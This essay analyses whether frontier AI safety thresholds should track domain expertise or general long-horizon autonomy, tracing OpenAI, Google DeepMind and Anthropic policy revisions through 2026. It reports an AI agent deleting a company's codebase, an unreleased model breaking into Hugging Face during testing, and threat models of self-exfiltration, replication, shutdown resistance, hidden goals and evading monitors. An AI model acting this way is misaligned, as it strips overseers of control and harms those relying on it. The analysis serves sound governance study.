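# Should dangerous-capability thresholds track domain expertise or general long-horizon autonomy?

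## What a capability threshold is and what it can be tied to

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy that sets out which model abilities require which safeguards. ("Frontier" means the most capable models of the day.) METR, an independent group that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Sixteen companies promised one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more did so later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and describe their thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable tiers of risk from its signatories. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document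 to show how its practices fit both sets of rules.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that requires new safeguards, more testing or a halt once a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve policies have such thresholds. Most are tied to a particular field, most often biological weapons, cyberattack or the automation of AI research. A threshold can instead be tied to how long or hard a task a model can carry out unaided, regardless of field. People who work on these policies disagree about which kind should trigger the safeguards.

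### How the rule works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes one such rule in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The "if" is the model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. The rule requires little beyond testing unless a model has the ability, so people who expect the ability next year and people who never expect it can agree to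 the same rule.

Frameworks often have more than one level. OpenAI uses two. High covers abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that could open unprecedented ones. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is often enough to trigger a response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. Similarly, OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

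### Why ability stands in for risk

Developers ultimately want to limit risk, meaning the probability of a harm together with its size. Aviation regulators can limit risk directly, by capping the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long records and know how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no such record and may fail in new ways. An alternative is to set thresholds by the computing power used in training, which some laws use as a first filter. Computing power is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats capability as a compromise because it is more closely tied to harm than computing power is and easier to measure than risk.

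*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes model capabilities as "an imperfect proxy for risk" and proposes that developers use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. The proxy is imperfect partly because the danger of a capability depends on conditions outside the model. A model that can coach someone through making a virus is less dangerous if the firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, and tests of the model alone can't detect whether they do.

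The wording of thresholds is also a problem, because developers write most of them in phrases like "meaningful assistance", which two honest testers can read differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, gave OpenAI 25% for the extent to which its thresholds were defined quantitatively.

### The two candidate triggers

A domain threshold is a capability threshold defined by what a model can do in one field of harm. The standard example is a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for instance, if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided.

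Such a threshold measures uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing something compared with the same person without it. The ideal test would give one group of capable non-experts the model, ordinary reference sources and basic equipment, give a control group everything except the model, and see who manages to build the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so the Carnegie primer lists substitutes, from most to least expensive. Testers can have participants work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, have a human expert play a future model over a messaging app to learn which steps people get stuck on, or put biology questions to the model, which was the usual method when the primer appeared. Those questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that a model is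 near it.

A general autonomy threshold is a capability threshold defined by how long or hard a task a model can complete unaided, whatever the field. For example, a model might reach the threshold by finishing a month-long project by itself, whether the project is an accounting system or a piece of chemistry. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Testers compare the model with a human worker rather than measuring uplift.

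Both kinds of threshold depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that looks incapable may do far better with another prompt, extra training or more tools. METR, for instance, chooses and adjusts the software around a model on a small set of practice tasks before running the actual test tasks. Seven of the twelve frameworks commit to some form of elicitation.

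### Knowledge, long tasks and supervision

The word "autonomy" causes confusion because discussions of dangerous AI tend to treat three things as one: knowing a field, completing a long task, and acting without supervision. A system can have one without the others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) gives AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as an example of great skill in one narrow field with no independence. A robotic lawn mower works unsupervised but has almost no skill. A future self-driving car better than any human driver would have both skill and independence, yet the paper rates its risk of escaping human control as negligible because it can do only one kind of thing.

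Task length is a separate matter. A long task here means something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

A long time horizon also does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for a long time. A note published by METR (2026), written by one of the main time horizon researchers, considers whether a model with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets a manager's usual feedback for three years or a person who does the whole job alone. It concludes that there is no right answer, because METR's tasks include no back-and-forth with a human. Supervision also depends partly on the people who deploy a model, who decide what it may access and who checks its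 work. A test of ability does not capture those decisions.

Actual thresholds mix the three properties. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. This threshold is tied to a domain but also requires a good deal of autonomy. The table omits supervision and shows combinations of the other two properties.

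| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **High skill in a field of harm** | A chat model that looks at a photograph of a novice's failed laboratory step and diagnoses the fault | Astra, for which OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities |
| **Low skill in any field of harm** | A shop's chatbot that answers questions about refunds | An agent that rebuilds a firm's accounts over a month of work but knows no more about pathogens or hacking than a textbook |

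Astra would trigger both thresholds if its horizon is long enough, and the refund chatbot would trigger neither. The laboratory adviser would trigger only the domain threshold, and the accounting agent would trigger only the general autonomy threshold.

### The case for domain thresholds

In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. Mass harm comes about through particular pathways. Someone who wants to kill with a pathogen has to obtain it, grow it and release it, and at present few people can.
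2. A model adds to the danger by making some pathway easier, so the best available sign of danger is ability at the steps that now stop people.
3. What blocks a pathway depends on the pathway. Screening DNA orders does nothing to protect a power grid from hackers, and patching software does nothing to stop a virus.
4. Testers can build tests for the steps of a known pathway, with control groups and harmless stand-ins.
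5. So the trigger for safeguards should be ability in a particular field.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) follows much the same reasoning. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) Karnofsky's criteria for a good trigger are that the ability might arrive fairly soon and could plausibly cause more than $100 billion in damage, or has a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The trigger should also make clear what to test and call for safeguards that are hard enough to need preparation. Karnofsky arrives at six candidates: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattack, one for persuasion and one for AI research.

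Safeguards are only partly specific to pathways, and Karnofsky's own sketch is evidence of the overlap. The expensive safeguards, which stop users from getting round the model's refusals and stop thieves from taking the weights, are much the same for weapons and for hacking. The main difference is how strong they have to be, since a lone novice is easier to keep out than a state. Some safeguards do belong to one field, such as removing pathogen research from the training data, but a developer that builds strong security for one threshold has already built most of the security it needs for the next.

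The argument also depends on the list of pathways being nearly complete. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, a sensible method that, as the wording makes clear, covers only the main paths that can be foreseen.

### The case for general autonomy thresholds

1. Large projects, harmful ones included, consist of many steps that depend on one another. People fail at them by losing track or not recovering from a mistake, as well as through ignorance.
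2. Planning, noticing errors and recovering from them are useful in every field. A model that gets better at long tasks in general therefore becomes more dangerous in all fields at once.
3. Those fields include some that no framework lists, because nobody has thought of the pathway yet.
4. An AI agent, meaning a model given tools and run in a loop so that it takes many steps towards a goal, can do harm through its own conduct. No malicious user is necessary, and uplift does not measure the danger, because there is no person whose chances have improved.
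5. So the trigger for safeguards should be the ability to carry out long tasks, whatever the field.

The choice of threshold depends largely on whether ability at long tasks spreads across fields, and METR's measurements support a weak version of that claim. Time horizons have grown exponentially in the other fields it examined as well as in software, but on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. A rising horizon in one field is therefore some evidence that horizons are rising in others, but poor evidence of how long those horizons are.

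The point about a model's own conduct seems to me-free of that difficulty, and it has examples.

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the incident as an example of irreversible actions that users had not anticipated. No domain threshold covers this kind of accident. A general autonomy threshold probably would not have caught it either, because deleting files requires access but very little time.

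Karnofsky lists triggers for general abilities such as planning, coordination and evasion of oversight, but only as further possibilities outside the main six. The concern is that models with these abilities could work together on large operations with "hard-to-predict risks". Such triggers do badly if a threshold must come with a specific story of harm. Their supporters can fairly reply that anyone who requires such a story is assuming the answer, because the worry is about harms for which nobody has a story. Karnofsky's partial substitute is the AI research threshold, which is defined by a model's ability to automate or speed up the making of better AI. It is tied to one field, but Karnofsky also values it as an indicator of general problem-solving.

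### Miss, false alarm and lead time

We can compare triggers this different by their misses, false alarms and lead time. A miss is a danger that arrives before any trigger has fired. A false alarm is a trigger that fires when there is no danger. Lead time is how long before the danger the trigger fires.

A general autonomy threshold would raise a false alarm on the accounting agent in the table if the agent could do no harm, while a domain threshold would miss the agent if it later caused a kind of harm that nobody had listed. Poor elicitation causes misses under either kind of threshold. False alarms delay useful products, and a developer that has spent heavily on a few of them may start to doubt the next alarm.

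Lead time matters because difficult safeguards are slow to build. Karnofsky writes that some, including reliable refusals and strong protection of model weights, may take long preparation or even new inventions. A trigger therefore needs to be a leading indicator, one that changes before the danger arrives.

Developers can get more warning by setting a threshold below the dangerous level, and for a time horizon they can estimate roughly how much. The METR note puts the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. It also reports a sixfold rise over the nine months before January 2026, or a doubling about every three and a half months. A threshold at half the dangerous length would therefore give about three and a half to seven months' warning, minus the week or two, at minimum, that METR needs to run the measurement. Every harmless model between the threshold and the dangerous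 length would also trigger it. For a domain threshold, the early warning comes from tests that are easier than the dangerous task, and the amount of warning depends on how quickly models progress from passing those tests to performing the task.

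## OpenAI's general autonomy category and its removal in 2025

For sixteen months OpenAI had something close to a general autonomy threshold. The first version of its frontier safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked four categories of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". OpenAI gave two reasons for including autonomy. It would let people run "scaled misuse that can adapt to environmental changes" and that resists attempts to shut it down, and it was "a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement, and resource acquisition". (Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control.) In April 2025 OpenAI split up the category, and only the part about AI research kept its own thresholds.

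### The four levels of 2023

OpenAI scored each model twice in every category, before and after adding safeguards. The levels for model autonomy were these.

| Level | What the model can do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Take single actions when told to | OpenAI could release it |
| **Medium** | Chain varied actions together and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or completing a freelance job; or finish well-specified coding tasks on a small practice codebase | OpenAI could release it |
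| **High** | Do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase, as a significant step towards improving itself | OpenAI had to tighten security, and could not release the model until safeguards brought its score down to Medium |
| **Critical** | Survive and copy itself in the wild at a profit with little instruction; or self-exfiltrate; or do AI research with no human help | OpenAI could not develop it further until safeguards brought its score down to High |

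High is much narrower than Medium or Critical. Medium covers any varied chain of actions, and Critical includes a model that can keep itself running without its developer, but a model reaches High only through machine-learning work. None of the levels is defined by how long a task takes. The accounting agent described earlier, which rebuilds a firm's books over a month, would have stayed at Medium. So would an agent that could run a month-long fraud, unless it could also keep itself running without its developer.

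OpenAI's reasons for the upper levels explain this narrow focus. A model that can do open-ended research engineering immediately speeds up AI research, though it may still lack computing power and the ability to sustain improvements. A model that can do the research entirely alone could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next. OpenAI cared about autonomy largely as a route to faster AI research, so the 2025 change was smaller than it looks.

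In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought autonomy was probably the most important of the four categories and that its upper levels were too high. Mowshowitz would have halted development at High, because Critical might follow soon after. Mowshowitz also raised the possibility of adding one or two categories for some mix of raw capability, intelligence and economic value, partly to catch unforeseen risks. This would have been a more general trigger than any OpenAI had.

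Autonomy also fitted badly with the practice of scoring a model again after adding safeguards. A model that refuses questions about pathogens scores lower on biology tests, and most customers lose nothing by it. But customers pay for an agent precisely because it can chain actions together and obtain what it needs. In a mock scorecard that OpenAI drew up to illustrate the format, safeguards brought model autonomy down from Medium to Low. The safeguarded model could then take only single actions on instruction, failed to buy server space and completed no freelance jobs. A company that sells agents could hardly ship that, so a false alarm about autonomy would have cost far more than one about biology. (OpenAI did leave itself a way out, by counting release to trusted customers alone as a possible safeguard.)

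OpenAI has not given this as its reason for dropping the category. But the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the practice of repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model "flawed". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, likewise calls the old approach to misuse safeguards "deeply confused" and says the new one avoids the problem.

### What OpenAI put in its place

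The 2025 version has two lists, the Tracked Categories and the Research Categories. OpenAI tests its models in the Tracked Categories before each covered release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. The Research Categories hold abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for tracking. For these, OpenAI promises to work on threat models and better measurement, and to publish summaries where feasible.

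OpenAI made the AI research part of model autonomy a Tracked Category, AI self-improvement. It made the ability to survive and self-copy a Research Category, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, and the ability to carry out long tasks alone another, Long-range Autonomy. Self-exfiltration got no level of its own. The nearest equivalent is a warning beside the High cyber level that a model that can evade sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted code) and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk if it also had long-range autonomy.

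OpenAI argued that faster AI research was a distinct risk with its own tests, while the threat models for the other two were "not yet sufficiently mature". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that the threats were distinct but thought it was clearly false that the threat models were immature. He argued that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that that week's results from the RepliBench benchmark suggested models were close to replicating on their own.

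A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical, which means fully automated AI research, if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, with the model producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Critics say the lagging indicator would be met too late, since three months at the faster pace would produce about three new generations. Anthropic chose a twofold speed-up for its own version of the threshold.

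At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At High, it must apply strict security controls and write a report on its safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm itself rather than through a malicious user. The report is required for High in any category. OpenAI no longer has to lower the model's score before release. This loosens the requirements, but the change is defensible because the danger arises mostly inside the company, where the model does research, and keeping the model from customers would do little to reduce it.

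The High level serves mainly as an early warning. OpenAI says that by that point it will need to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research and security that the Critical level requires. It does not estimate how much time would pass between the two levels.

### A test that can clear a model but cannot stop one

OpenAI defines Long-range Autonomy as the ability to carry out "a long-horizon sequence of actions sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". The definition includes deceiving people when the plan requires it.

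The category's only safeguard is a misalignment report, which is required when a model is rated High or Critical in biology, cyberattack or AI self-improvement. A high autonomy score alone does not trigger the report or any other requirement. A low score on tests of long-range autonomy can help clear a model, however, because OpenAI may argue in the report that the model is safe if it cannot act alone. The four other arguments OpenAI may use are that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, that overseers would catch it, and that it lacks the access to do harm.

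OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under the new rules, to be below High in all three Tracked Categories. The rules therefore did not require a misalignment report, and would not have required one however well the two models handled long tasks.

### Long-range autonomy against OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable".

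OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Long-range autonomy meets both the plausibility and severity criteria by definition, because OpenAI defines it as enough autonomy to carry out a High threat, and High threats already meet them. But requiring an identified pathway excludes the unforeseen harms that a general threshold is meant to catch.

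A risk is net new if the same kind of actor could not have caused the outcome at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. A severe cyberattack with no human directing it clearly meets this test.

The requirement that harm be immediate or beyond remedy is harder to apply. During a long task, somebody may notice and step in, but the criterion applies to the outcome rather than the preparation, and making a pathogen also takes months. Only some outcomes of long-range autonomy would qualify. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a model that had managed to copy itself and survive would be very difficult to control. A slow fraud is easier to stop and partly reversible.

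OpenAI's strongest argument for removing the category is about measurement. Its tests must closely track the potential for severe harm, and a general measure such as the time horizon tracks the length of mostly harmless tasks. Yet OpenAI is willing to use tests of long-range autonomy as evidence that a model is safe. These positions are consistent only if the tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one, which may well be true. A model that cannot finish a day's ordinary work alone is unlikely to manage a week-long attack, but one that can finish the work might still fail at the attack.

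AI self-improvement does not obviously meet these criteria better than long-range autonomy does. Faster research does not kill anyone by itself, and any harm would come from what the resulting models can do. OpenAI's case for tracking self-improvement is that a rapid acceleration "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". This seems an equally good reason for caution about long-range autonomy, so the criteria, applied evenly, would probably include both categories or neither.

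### Is autonomy only a means?

Under OpenAI's definition, long-range autonomy is a way to carry out threats that belong to other categories. This is mostly right for deliberate misuse. A terrorist with an agent that can work for long periods still has to complete the steps that stop people from making a pathogen, and an agent with no skill at those steps helps little.

This approach works less well when a model combines several moderate abilities. Suppose a model scores just below High in biology and cyberattack but can work for weeks, hire contractors and lie to suppliers. It might be able to carry out a High threat through persistence, which would meet the definition of Long-range Autonomy, but it would not trigger the report without a High rating in some category. OpenAI could reasonably reply that any model able to do this is High in biology, whatever its score, but that helps only if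 the biology tests give the model weeks to work and people to hire. The tests OpenAI described in 2025 examine whether a model can supply useful information at each stage of making a weapon and whether it can use tools, for example to order materials online.

OpenAI recognises Autonomous Replication and Adaptation as a danger in itself, independent of skill in biology or hacking. It defines the category as the ability to cause severe harm by surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, gathering resources and committing crimes, without using abilities from the Tracked Categories. OpenAI's listed response is to make this a Tracked Category, but it sets no level of ability at which it would do so.

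### Google DeepMind's autonomy level

Google DeepMind also began with an autonomy category. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, listed Autonomy beside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and described it as the risk of people misusing models with "agency and flexible action/tool use over long time horizons". A model reached the category's only level if it could obtain resources without help, use them to rent computers, and keep more copies of itself running on those computers. Although the description mentions long time horizons, this level is closer to OpenAI's 2023 Critical level than to a threshold on task length, and the month-long accounting agent would not have reached it either.

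Google's stated reason was that such a model could pose "difficult-to-predict and large-magnitude risks", because it could adapt to many kinds of harmful activity and would not run short of resources. OpenAI later gave a very similar reason for tracking AI self-improvement. But OpenAI decided against an autonomy threshold because there was no mature threat model, whereas Google saw unpredictability as a reason to have one.

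Google was also unusually specific about lead time. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data, algorithms and computing power) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the early tests so that a model passed them while still more than one such interval away from the dangerous level. OpenAI planned in 2023 to test more often, at every doubling of effective compute, but stated no such safety margin.

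Google's separate autonomy level had a large gap because it covered only misuse. Google left systems that act against people on their own initiative to a future version of its framework. It dropped the level in the second version, in February 2025, two months before OpenAI split up its model autonomy category.

### How precise the thresholds are

Outside reviewers have found little precision in any company's thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often lacked a measurable condition. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 75% for governance but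 only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds.

The fivefold speed-up is the only capability threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework with a number for the size of the effect. The other sign of Critical, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", is much more open to interpretation. This is awkward because the precise sign is a lagging one, which can be observed only after the speed-up has happened.

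Most of the companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard had a row for "unknown unknowns" as well as the autonomy category. The 2025 version has no such row, though it retains periodic reviews of its categories. The reviewers scored what companies had put in writing against the standards of industries with decades of practice, so a low score means that outsiders can't easily tell when a threshold should be triggered, not that the company is careless.

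### The version in force

The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI said that it "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The announcement followed signs that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level, and an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

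OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before any such update. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. No third version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December.

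General autonomy has since reappeared elsewhere, including in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on Californian and European rules. The framework has three tiers for "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At the first tier, a model reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks but falls short of human experts. At the second, it roughly matches an expert on long, complex work and can reliably evade detection. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and evades detection so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control.

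These tiers are closer to a general autonomy threshold than anything in the 2023 version because they cover complex work of any kind. The bar for harm is also far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement, and does not tie specific safeguards to each tier. The upper two tiers require skill at evading oversight as well as at long tasks, so they would miss a highly capable agent that does great damage by mistake and doesn't try to hide it.

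The other route is the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI now requires this for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. The requirement applies whether or not the model has been shown to be dangerous at biology or hacking. A domain finding can add a stricter rule. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools because Astra may have Critical cyber abilities.

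OpenAI does not say how it decides that a model is as capable as Sol, so this trigger is no more precise than the old ones. But false alarms are much less disruptive, because a harmless model that triggers the rule can keep working, and the monitoring takes only roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

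## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

In 2025 OpenAI dropped the thresholds in its autonomy category except those for AI research. Anthropic had begun a similar change six months earlier, and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the steps. The first version, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without help. By July 2026 the policy had a threshold based on how fast AI is improving, and in November Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet that threshold.

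### The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

Anthropic's 2023 policy tested for autonomy using what Anthropic later quoted as "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". A model that could do such tasks would need the safeguards Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which protect against misuse and theft of the weights.

In October 2024, version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint for software tasks of about the same length. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer apply them automatically. Anthropic explained that it had first chosen these abilities to have "some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that they did not require ASL-3 at the levels it had picked.

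The checkpoint came closer to a general autonomy threshold than anything in OpenAI's framework because it was stated in hours of work, but it covered only software. Models had exceeded the checkpoint's range by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon METR estimated at about twelve hours. By then, however, Anthropic's decisions depended on whether a model could do the work of the company's research staff, which could not be determined from a long time horizon alone.

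In the 2024 revision, Anthropic also dropped its fixed safety margin. Under the first policy, tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The new policy replaced the margin with "informal estimates" of how further training would affect a model. It also allowed six months' worth of improvements between full rounds of testing, up from three, because teams had been rushing.

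### From task length to research work

Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic reasoned that such models could bring advances too fast and unpredictable for anyone to evaluate, and that they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. In the second reason, Anthropic treats AI research as a sample of general ability, much as Karnofsky does.

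In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold into two levels. The first covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the second covered one that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", meaning the growth of effective compute.

A researcher's job is harder to test than a list of tasks because much of it is deciding what to try and noticing when a result looks wrong. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds. But the judgement had become more subjective than the company liked, and it conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

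Anthropic responded by no longer relying on the judgement of whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its policy already required a written case for any model above the lower level, identifying how the model might pursue goals of its own and what Anthropic had done about it. Anthropic promised a similar report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a vague threshold when the safeguard is a report, but it would be much harder to adopt for a safeguard as expensive as a pause.

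### The February 2026 rewrite

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had committed to stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Version 3.0, which came two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, an executive said the reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

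The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a real problem, but it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge.

Version 3.0 also changed the research threshold to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, which are very different thresholds. In April, version 3.1 specified that the threshold measures how fast AI systems improve.

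Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a researcher there, used different models to estimate what that implies for productivity. One was the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the formula multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8, even if AI helps only with code. All of the models Kwa tried gave a multiplier above 2.

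Those figures assume the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. One reader replied from experience that a team with coding agents tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Even if 2.8 is right, it does not mean AI is improving 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power, which faster coding does not provide.

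### What "dramatic acceleration" means

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, defines the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers it met in either of two situations:

1. **Replacement.** Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. **Dramatic acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the pace that they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

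The policy illustrates a doubled pace of progress with an example. In the baseline year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace fits two such years of progress into one, so the gains multiply to 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than adding up to 18-fold. At a steady doubled pace, the ninefold gain takes six months.

Developers can speed up AI research a good deal without meeting this definition. The following cases use invented numbers with the same ninefold baseline.

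| Case | Yearly gain without AI's help | Actual yearly gain | Dramatic acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 9× | 81× | Yes |
| AI writes most of the code, but a shortage of chips limits experiments | 9× | 27× | No, because the pace is only 1.5 times the baseline |
| A huge purchase of chips doubles the pace | 81× | 81× | No, because AI is not the cause |
| Progress would have slowed, and AI keeps it at the old pace | 3× | 9× | No, because the pace has not risen |

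The last case prompted the July revision. In it, AI has doubled the pace of progress from what it would otherwise have been, since 3 × 3 = 9, but AI is improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because whatever was slowing progress might keep offsetting AI's help. The threshold is meant to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI builds better AI ever faster. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

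The revision follows from the stated purpose, so I would not call it a loosening disguised as a clarification. But it leaves out a situation that deserves attention, in which a company in the last row has handed most of its research to models and depends on them to keep going. If those models had hidden goals, they would have ample opportunity to act on them.

A separate threshold in the same policy covers part of this risk. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Autonomy is still one of its conditions, and the others depend on how people use the model.

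### What follows when the threshold is met

A model that meets the threshold counts as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, but this does not by itself stop any work at the company. If the public version of a risk report on such a model leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must give an external reviewer a nearly complete version and let the reviewer publish an assessment.

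The other consequence depends on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic must match them or delay. Neither condition holds in a close race with less careful companies, so this requirement to delay would not apply.

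Anthropic recommends far more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this level should be able to show that neither teams backed by the strongest states nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, which it had begun by April 2026, and complete logs of critical development work.

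### The risk reports of 2026

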